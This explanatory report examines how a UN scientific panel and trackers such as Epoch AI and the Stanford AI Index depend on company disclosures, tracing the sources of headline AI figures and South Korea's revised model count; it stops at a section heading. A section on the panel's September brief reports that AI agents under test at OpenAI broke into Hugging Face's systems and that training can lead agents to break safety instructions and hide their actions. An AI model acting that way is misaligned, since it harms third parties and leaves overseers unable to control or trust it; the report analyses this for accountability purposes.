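# How an international AI assessment depends on company disclosures and independent trackers

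## What a global AI stocktake would measure and who holds the data

In international policy, a stocktake is a recurring review in which states judge their collective progress from shared evidence. The best-known is the Paris Agreement's stocktake on climate change. Article 14 requires the parties to assess their collective progress towards the agreement's purpose and long-term goals, first in 2023 and then every five years (UNFCCC, *Global stocktake referred to in Article 14 of the Paris Agreement*, 2023). Each round takes two years and has a data-gathering, a technical and a political phase, according to LSE's *What is the Global Stocktake?*.

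AI has no such review. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), a column by the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio, proposes an "AI Paris Agreement" with regular reviews and shared evaluation standards. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two weeks earlier, nine heads of state and government and nine companies had signed the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations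 in a standard format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and the American and Chinese governments did not. For now the nearest thing to an AI stocktake is the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

AI has no agreed target comparable to the Paris Agreement's goal of holding global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, which lets anyone with a temperature record work out how far off the world is. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, proposes one that would limit growth in the computing used for training to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

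States do not agree on which changes count as progress. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could have a basic level of computing power. They would welcome a rise in computing power, but a government worried about losing control of AI could see the same rise as a warning.

An AI stocktake would rest on indicators, which are quantities that reviewers track over time to see how AI or its risks are changing. States supply few of them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on the capabilities and effects of current AI systems, and that private companies guard much of it for commercial reasons.

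The data that does reach the public comes through disclosures and trackers. A disclosure is information that a developer (a company or other body that trains AI models) releases about itself, by choice or because a law requires it. A tracker is a non-state or intergovernmental project that collects, estimates and publishes AI data. Trackers rely heavily on disclosures, so the two sources are less independent than they look.

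### The indicators and who can see them

Computing power can be measured by two different figures. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer can calculate it from its own records, and a company that rents out the machines can come close, but outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

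The other figure is the world's stock of AI chips. Because chips differ in speed, trackers convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre chip) that would provide the same computing power. A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. Suppliers have the best data. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A few companies' sales records would be nearly enough to determine the global total, but those records are private. The chapter's figure of 17.1 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 is an Epoch AI estimate based on revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. The series covers only Nvidia and Google before 2024, so it omits some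 chips from those years.

Outsiders have better data on the number of models released, since releases are usually public, but they need a rule for which models to count. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database covers more than 3,500 models. Its curators mark a model as notable if it improved on the best result in a recognised test, gathered over 1,000 citations, mattered historically or was widely used. For 2025 the AI Index chapter shows 95 notable models, 87 of them from industry. Stanford HAI warns that this hand-picked list is "not a census". It can miss models that companies build and keep for themselves. Even a released model may reveal little about its internals. Developers offered access to 45 of the 95 through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding a copy.

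That access is enough to run a test, so test results are the easiest indicator for outsiders to check. Anyone who can reach a model can put the same questions to it and compare scores. Before release, however, developers test their models themselves, hold the results and decide which to publish. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that outside evaluators need more time and more direct access to models, training data and internal evaluations than they get, and that companies typically have no strong incentive to grant it. Stanford HAI's full *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report how capable their models are, but that reporting of safety and fairness test results is spotty. The report's co-chairs add that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report".

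Use is almost the reverse case, because the developer has records of requests to its own service that show how many people use it and for how long. Outsiders mostly have to ask people. Stanford HAI reports that 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years of its arrival, and that 88% of organisations use AI. Neither figure measures how much anyone uses it, so a person who tried a chatbot once and a programmer who runs one all day could both count as users. A state could improve on this with an official survey, but only for its own territory.

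A data centre's operator and the utility that meters its supply can measure its energy use directly. States see part of it through building permits and grid applications. Outsiders can track construction, as Epoch AI does for large AI data centres using satellite images and permit records. The best-known global figure is estimated from chip sales rather than meter readings. Stanford HAI reports that AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, about New York state's peak demand. Epoch AI calculated this by taking the total rated power of the leading AI chips sold over the years, 11.8 gigawatts, and multiplying it by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment.

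The provenance of a number is the chain of sources it passed through, back to whoever first measured or asserted it. The 29.6 gigawatts and the 17.1 million H100-equivalents both come from chip sales, so if the sales estimate is 20% too high, both figures are likely to be too high. A reader who takes the energy figure as confirmation of the computing figure has counted the same evidence twice. Diplomatic texts lengthen the chain when they repeat figures from other sources. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a voluntary text from the 2026 UN climate conference, states that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, a figure from the International Energy Agency. The same pledge recognises the need for common methods of measurement.

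Incidents, the cases where AI causes harm or nearly does, are the hardest to observe. If a model misbehaves inside a company, the company's staff may be the only people who know. If it harms a customer, the customer also knows, and a regulator may too if the law requires a report. Outside trackers mostly record incidents that someone has made public. Stanford HAI counts 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects more harm and how much reflects more attention. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, says that collections such as the OECD's and the AI Incident Database "just scratch the surface". Near misses are probably the worst covered, and Guterres singled them out in Barbados as something countries should be more open about.

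### Three trackers

Epoch AI started in 2021, and its data is free. Besides the model database, it publishes test scores, estimates of chip sales and ownership, data on AI companies and polls on AI use. Most of its donated money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient Giving accounts for about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in stated amounts. Of that, $22.7 million came in October 2026. Epoch AI also does work for companies it tracks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for the EU's AI Office and the British government, and it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its staff say they look for full editorial independence when they choose partners, and they promise to disclose industry sponsorship. A stocktake built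 on Epoch AI's figures would depend on one donor's continued interest and on an institute that works for some of the companies it tracks, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that has tracked the field since 2017. It is led by a steering committee of academics and industry figures, including James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom the report also lists under the OECD. The institute relies on philanthropic support, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. A third-party wiki, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, lists the funders of the 2026 edition as Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, Quid and Infosys. If this second-hand list is right, Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI's main donor, also helps fund the AI Index.

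The AI Index mostly compiles data from other organisations. For 2026 its sources included Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn and McKinsey. The Index acknowledges that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the field's data. Its model counts, global chip total and power estimate all come from Epoch AI, so agreement between the Index and Epoch AI on any of these is not evidence that the number is right. The two have also worked together on a report about the cost of developing AI.

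OECD.AI is a website run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body funded mostly by its member states. The OECD launched the site in 2020 to support its AI Principles, which over 50 countries have endorsed. *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes the site's national policy dashboards, live charts of investment and research, and AI Incidents Monitor. The site has government data on policies, including information on national AI strategies from the European Commission. Much of its other data comes from outside government, and *Partners*, another page on the site, says that a lot of AI information is "beyond the government's reach". The Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia provides live metrics, with data from Event Registry (a news database), Microsoft Research, the publisher Elsevier, GitHub and LinkedIn. OECD.AI does not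 list Epoch AI or the AI Index among the sources for its live charts, but both it and the AI Index use data from GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

### True, complete, repeatable

Anyone who wants to use one of these numbers in a stocktake needs to know whether it matches the chips, models or events it describes, whether it covers the whole world or only the part that publishes data, and whether somebody will be able to produce it again in the same way for the next review.

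A number can be strong on one of these and weak on another. The 95 notable models may all be real and properly classified, but the list would still omit any notable model that Epoch AI's curators hadn't heard of. The chip total is meant to cover the major chip designers, but it is entirely an estimate.

Reproducing a published count is hard even when nobody withholds data. Epoch AI updates its data file daily, according to its *Data on AI Models* (2025), and keeps adding older models as well as new ones. The AI Index therefore works from a dated snapshot of the database, taken on 12 February for the 2026 edition. Two editions of the Index may give different counts for the same year.

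Developers can also stop publishing, and many have become more secretive. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they reveal, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year. One indicator affected by this secrecy is the parameter count, the number of numerical values a model learns in training, which roughly indicates its size. The largest reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this apparent plateau is unreliable because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the counts for several of their largest models. The indicator has become a broken series, meaning that its later values can't be compared with earlier ones because the source or the method changed.

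## The UN scientific panel's first report, traced to its sources

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the UN's only standing body for regular scientific assessment of AI. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

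Each year the members must write a summary report that is relevant to policy but makes no policy recommendations, and they can add shorter thematic briefs. Military AI is outside their remit. Their task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research", so their work is closer to a literature review than to the work of a statistical office.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. They first met in March and published their first report on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In those three months or so, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the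 report took "about a month and a half" to write and that its data extend through May. In the United Nations transcript, she calls the text the minimum that all 40 members agree on. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises a first comprehensive report in 2027.

### No power to demand data

The resolution doesn't oblige any government or company to give the panel information. The members may set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts". The UN General Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to support the panel through voluntary contributions, such as paying for travel from developing countries, but it doesn't ask them for data. The resolution requires disclosure only from the members, who must declare their financial, professional and personal interests when they stand for the panel and keep the declaration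 current.

Some other public bodies can compel companies to disclose information. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. California's attorney general has served a subpoena. The UN panel also wrote about the incident, but it could only ask for information or read what others had released.

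### Where the main numbers come from

The panel's report has 386 numbered references, and readers can use them to follow most of its headline figures at least one step back.

The report's evidence begins with a chart of AI test scores that the panel adapted from Epoch AI. The chart plots the best published score on three difficult tests, so it leaves out results that developers don't publish. The accompanying text also relies on Epoch AI for its figures on two of the tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the top score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On the third test, Humanity's Last Exam, top scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. For those scores, the panel cites the leaderboard of Scale AI, a company that sells training data to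 AI developers.

The panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. It cites Stanford's AI Index, which takes its model counts from Epoch AI. The three figures add up to 107, but the Index's research chapter shows 95 notable models for the same year. The most likely reason is that the Index's count changed after publication.

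The panel also puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. It cites *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, two of them from Epoch AI. Nobody has a full list of the world's clusters, so if operators in one country are more secretive than those in another, that country's share will look too small. In places the panel drops the word "known". Its executive summary refers to "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers", and a chart caption makes the much bigger claim that the United States has close to 75% of *global* AI computing capacity. At the launch a reporter put the American and Chinese share of global AI computing power at roughly 90%, and neither co-chair corrected her.

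The claim that over a billion people use conversational AI every week has a weaker basis. It appears in the executive summary without a reference. The closest thing to a source is a footnote on worldwide adoption in the body of the report, which says that OpenAI reports nearly one billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone and that other providers report hundreds of millions. The OpenAI figure comes from a company communication of 27 February 2026 that accompanied a $110 billion funding round. The panel notes that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms, so "over a billion" looks like its own inference from several companies' claims. The inference is plausible, but adding the companies' figures would count a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. The same paragraph of the report warns readers to treat headline figures on AI deployment with caution because companies exaggerate.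 UN News' *'The science is here'* repeats the billion figure as fact.

The panel also generalizes from one company to the industry. It writes that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", but cites only an April 2026 blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Other developers may well have similar figures, but the post can't establish that. It also doesn't explain how Google counts lines that a model wrote and an engineer then edited.

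The panel cites Anthropic's posts in several passages on cybersecurity. In a box on Anthropic's Mythos model, it describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. These discoveries are easier to check than a user count, since anyone can read the code of both programs. The box also includes figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, although its own numbers imply an increase of at least 1,300%. Elsewhere, it cites the same two Anthropic posts to support the claim that developers across the industry set their own risk thresholds without external verification.

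Some evidence from companies is hard to recognise without the reference list. The panel reports that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The reference is a trade magazine article about a product of Sber Health, a Russian company the panel doesn't name in the text.

Other parts of the report draw more on research from outside the AI companies. The panel cites a randomised trial of AI tutoring with nearly a thousand school students in Türkiye, and Danish data that show almost no effect of AI on wages or hours. It relies on METR, a nonprofit that runs its own tests on AI agents, to gauge the pace of progress. METR rates each software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and finds that the length of the tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven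 months.

The table sets out the provenance of these claims.

| Claim in the panel's report | Source the panel cites | Original source | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores of about 95% on GPQA Diamond and 88% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's collection of test results | Tracker |
| Top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam | Scale AI | Scale AI's leaderboard | Company that supplies developers |
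| 59 notable models from the US, 35 from China, 13 from elsewhere | AI Index | Epoch AI's list of models | Tracker quoting a tracker |
| 75% of computing power in the 500 largest known clusters is in the US | Pilz and colleagues | The same paper's dataset | Researchers' estimate |
| Length of software tasks doubles every four to seven months | METR | METR's own tests | Independent evaluator |
| Over a billion weekly users | None in the summary; OpenAI in the body | OpenAI and other providers | Company statements |
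| AI writes 75% of developers' new code | Google | Google | Company statement |
| Mythos found flaws that were decades old | Anthropic | Anthropic | Company statement, partly checkable |
| 423 Firefox security fixes in one month | Mozilla | Mozilla | Software maker's own records |
| Health assistant is 93% accurate | Trade magazine | Probably Sber Health | Company result in the trade press |

### Several citations, one source

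A reader who counts references will overestimate how much separate evidence the panel had, partly because some sources are listed more than once. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is listed twice, once for its website and once for a copy on a preprint server. The 2026 AI Index is also listed twice, under the institute's name and under its editors' names. METR's study of task length appears as a blog post and as a conference paper, and METR's page of updated results has a third entry. Epoch AI has at least five entries, though these cover different datasets and articles.

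The harder cases involve different works that draw on the same data. The panel writes that a few companies in a few countries dominate frontier AI, and it cites the AI Index and Epoch AI's database of models as support. The AI Index takes its model counts from Epoch AI, so if Epoch AI's curators had missed twenty Chinese models, both sources would omit them.

The panel's evidence that progress has sped up comes from a chart on a single Epoch AI web page, but it is stronger than that suggests because the chart contains two measurements. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines roughly 40 tests, has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The doubling time of METR's measure of task length fell from 6.6 months to 4.6. An arithmetic mistake at Epoch AI would not have changed METR's results. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both depend on access to models from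 the same few developers, and a developer that trained its models heavily for software tests could raise both.

The panel's charts of capital spending and AI company revenue also share a source, Epoch AI, but the citation doesn't show that the underlying figures differ in quality. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle report their capital spending to investors and face legal penalties for false accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for nearly all of the $73 billion in annualised revenue on the other chart, were private companies when the panel was writing, so no such accounts backed their figures.

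The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't grade its sources by type, so readers have to do so themselves. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, made this problem worse by saying in the panel's press release that the realities it describes are now "independently verified". Gill was talking about the unequal benefits of AI, and much of the panel's evidence on that subject comes from outside the companies. But the panel's job was to summarise research, and its account of its three months of work mentions no attempt to verify anything.

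### What the panel could not see

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges its dependence on developers. It writes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, though laws require some disclosures. It concludes that without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Ressa similarly said at the launch that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share".

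The panel's source for this statement is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than if different people had reached it separately. The Safety Report has no power to compel companies to disclose information either. It synthesises published research, including developers' publications about their own models, and its drafts go out for review. Reviewers of the 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Company reviewers can catch technical mistakes, but they have an interest in softening unwelcome findings, and reviewing a draft doesn't oblige them to share internal test results.

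At the end of its report the panel lists seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to growth across an economy
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI raises the risk that non-state groups use biological or chemical agents
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
- what effects the global AI supply chain has
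- whether rules and other governance instruments work in practice
- how AI affects individuals and societies over time

More research could narrow all of these gaps, but several also require data that companies hold. The panel points to a lack of standard measurement and reporting of environmental impact, and Ressa said at the launch that this prevents anyone from comparing energy and water footprints. The panel also wants developers to give national statistical offices more access to their economic data, in a form that protects users' privacy. Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of about ten, and usage records could replace some of the assumptions behind them. The list of gaps doesn't include the capabilities of unreleased models, although the panel discusses developers' private knowledge at length elsewhere.

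### Donors and critics

The panel thanks four donors for money and help in kind but does not give the amounts. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that grew out of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's fortune.

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown its independence from industry or from states. They objected that it had not published the size and conditions of the donations or the members' individual interests. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a committee review them in confidence. Tucker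 and colleagues prefer publication, and they would add a standing committee that can exclude a member from a topic. They stress that the missing details are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

Tucker and colleagues' objection to the panel's evidence is more important for a stocktake. They point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, then bases its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The reference list supports much of the complaint. The figures for weekly users and AI-written code come from companies, and the panel's only corrections are a footnote on the first and the word "reportedly" on the second. The complaint is less convincing for one of their examples, METR's doubling time, because METR is not a developer and publishes its method.

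They also ask how the panel chose its topics, and why it reports a broad consensus when its mandate includes documenting disagreement. The text doesn't show which findings all 40 members accepted easily and which they argued over. Ressa described the report as a minimum, which suggests that some members would have gone further, but the report doesn't show where.

The panel has partly answered the question of its political independence. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues said it was unclear whether the AI panel would face anything similar. The preliminary report states that the panel had full discretion over its content and that its drafting staff answer to the members on substance. Bengio told reporters that people with experience of the IPCC's political wrangling had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. In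 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries argues that complete separation also carries a risk, because governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and institutions that fail to balance science and politics lose their authority.

The question of money returned in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues and Tech Policy Press, which published their critique, disclosed ties that could draw similar criticism. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received Omidyar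 Network grants.

### The September brief

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows how the panel works when one company holds most of the evidence. The brief deals with the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel released it as an advance unedited version on 21 September 2026, two months after the incident became public.

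On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated attack had hit it. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, the panel might have known about the attack but not its cause.

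OpenAI also changed its explanation. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which OpenAI updated between July and September, says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, ones their developers didn't intend, to solve hard tasks. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI uses only internally, so outsiders can't simply rerun the test. Hugging Face could check what had happened on its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of how it had trained the model and set up the test.

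The panel drew strong conclusions from this material. Its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It also says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which is a more ordinary failure. How much weight each explanation gets affects who is blamed. Nguyen and colleagues argue that talk of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents draws attention away from management's decisions and could help the company defend itself. The panel can't subpoena the records of those decisions, so it has to rely on what the companies and other researchers make available.

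The panel plans further briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. The next steps it listed in July also include consulting scientists and taking input from the Global Dialogue, but not collecting its own data. At its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

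## The Stanford AI Index's count of notable models and South Korea's correction

When Stanford's AI Index came out in April 2026, it listed 50 notable AI models from American institutions for 2025. The UN panel used the Index as its source but gave the figure as 59. The number had risen after the Index's editors switched to a newer copy of Epoch AI's database, at about the time the South Korean government complained about the Index's count for South Korea.

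The Index appeared on 13 April. Its research chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), showed 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. South Korea's science ministry initially welcomed the result. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the country's rise from fourth place to third, and that the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, credited the new government's support for AI.

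On 23 April the ministry said that models were missing and that South Korea's count would rise to 8. It had asked Stanford for additional verification, according to DigitalToday (2026). Four of the eight were from LG AI Research, and one each from Naver Cloud, Upstage, NC AI and SK Telecom. The April chapter already credited LG with four, and only LG and Naver were on the original list, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from the day of the announcement, so the three missing models were Upstage's Solar Open 100B, NC AI's VARCO and SK Telecom's A.X K1. All three came from a government programme to develop home-grown models. With the correction, all five of the programme's models were on the list, as The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) points out.

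A South Korean research institute's report, 권 (2026), *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제*, still used the old count of five South Korean models on 29 May. By 8 June, a Taiwanese news article, 吳 (2026), *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, was using the new counts of 59, 35 and 8.

### What caused each change

The two versions of the Index differ as follows.

| | April version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the Epoch AI snapshot | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
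| United States, 2025 | 50 | 59 |
| China, 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Other places shown, 2025 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of these counts | 89 | 107 |
| All notable models, 2025 | 95 | 102 |
| All notable models, 2024 | 98 | 98 |

The ministry's request is the most likely reason South Korea's count changed. The new snapshot dates from the day before the ministry's announcement, and the new count matches the one the ministry announced. However, this account comes from the ministry and the Korean press. The revised report gives the new snapshot date in a footnote but doesn't explain why the count changed.

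No comparable complaint from the United States or China is known. Late additions probably account for part of the rise in their counts. Epoch AI's criteria page, *Inclusion*, says that less prominent models can take months to appear, so a snapshot taken six weeks after the end of the year was likely to miss some. The revised charts show two more 2025 models for Google and one more each for OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia.

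The total rose by only 7 while the country counts rose by 18, so new models can't be the whole explanation. The Index counts a model once for every country in which one of its authors has an affiliation, so a model by American and Chinese researchers adds one to both countries' counts. In April the country counts added up to six fewer than the total, so at least six models didn't appear under any country in the chart. Now they add up to five more than the total. Epoch AI probably filled in or corrected the countries of models it already had. Some of South Korea's missing models may have been on the list with no country attached. The double counting also explains how the UN panel's three figures can add up to 107 when the revised Index has only 102 models.

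A change in criteria is a much less likely cause, because the totals for every year from 2014 to 2024 are the same in both versions. If Epoch AI had changed its rules between February and April and applied them to the whole database, some of those totals would almost certainly have changed too.

The revision also reversed the chapter's finding that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. The April counts were 95 for 2025 and 98 for 2024, but the revised count for 2025 is 102. The overview in Stanford HAI's revised report still states the original finding.

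Neither comparison is reliable, because the count for a recent year keeps growing as Epoch AI's staff add models to it. The 2025 edition of the Index counted 40 American models for 2024, 15 Chinese, 3 French and one each from four other countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025). That makes about 60, but a year later the total for 2024 had risen to 98. If the count for 2025 grows in the same proportion, it will reach around 150.

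### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI's database accepts a model if reliable documentation shows that it exists, if it has a component that learns, and if somebody has actually trained it. Epoch AI's staff then mark it as notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

- over 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
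- over a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- historical significance on a similar scale
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

To count as recognised, a benchmark needs 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The cost threshold rises as training gets more expensive. If the most expensive model to date had cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost.

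Few models gather 5,000 citations within months of release, so a new model usually has to qualify in another way. Two of the other criteria, cost and monthly users, depend on figures that developers hold. If a company publishes neither, its model can still qualify through a benchmark result or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff, but someone at Epoch AI first has to notice the model.

Some of South Korea's eight models probably qualified because of their cost, a narrower benchmark or staff discretion. In a September interview with ZDNet Korea, *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (김, 2026), Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, said that Korean-language models had not yet reached the top of the global benchmarks that the Index follows. The Index's count gives each of the eight the same weight as the strongest American model.

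Epoch AI's criteria for notable models have changed, and the public record of the changes is poor. A 2024 copy of its *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. The database's front page still gives 1,000, while the criteria page gives 5,000. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had three entries, the latest from July 2025, and none mentioned the citation threshold.

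Coverage is also uneven, which is the main reason the list isn't a census. In June 2026 the list held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, and Epoch AI expects its coverage of more specialised fields such as audio generation to be worse. For a family of related models, the staff prefer to list the version that used the most computing power, and they add others only if those are notable in their own right. They find new models through news coverage, benchmarks, announcements from key AI companies and a weekly automated web search, so they are more likely to miss a model that gets little attention abroad.

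### A ministry that supplies the data

On 30 June, South Korea's science ministry and National Information Society Agency opened an AI policy centre whose work includes collecting information on Korean models and passing it to foreign evaluators. 장 (2026) describes the plan in a ZDNet Korea article, *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*. Lee Yong-jin, an official at the agency, said that Stanford's and other global indices sometimes lack accurate data on South Korea and so fail to reflect its work. ZDNet Korea had also asked Stanford to recheck the April count.

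The dispute began with the 2024 edition of the Index, which counted 109 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) from the United States, 20 from China, 8 from Britain and none from South Korea. The ministry objected through its consulate in San Francisco and named models from Naver, LG, Samsung, Konan Technology and NCSoft. 장 notes that Korean companies had made counting their models harder for outsiders, because they differ in whether they publish papers, technical reports and benchmark results, and whether they open their models to outside users.

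There is a good case that the ministry is simply making the list more accurate. It named specific models, which anyone can look up. Other countries can also seek corrections, since Epoch AI invites everyone to report missing models by email. South Korea's count rose from five models to eight, but it stayed in third place. The United States gained nine models in the same revision, more than South Korea's total.

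South Korea gained far more in proportion, though. Its count rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the United States and 17% for China. Adding one model can change a small count by a large percentage, and France, with one model, could double its total with a single successful complaint. To get a correction, a government needs staff who read the Index, know their country's developers and can write to Stanford with evidence. Many governments don't have such staff, so their countries' missing models will remain uncounted.

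The ministry also has a stake in the result. The government aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and it plans to put 530 billion won into the model programme by 2027, according to 吳. *독파모 4개 팀 모두 해냈다…美 에포크AI '주목할 모델' 선정* (김, 2026) reports that in August the ministry announced that Epoch AI had listed new models from all four teams then in the programme, and presented this as proof of world-class competitiveness. Such an announcement will be weaker evidence once the policy centre supplies information for these entries, because the ministry will be citing a list it helped to fill, about models it funded.

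The evidence favours treating the three models added in April as a genuine correction. But if such corrections become routine, each could be accurate while the comparison between countries gets worse. To take made-up figures, a list that is 95% complete for South Korea and 60% complete for Indonesia would be less useful for ranking the two than one that is 60% complete for both.

### Twelve million people or 1.2 million

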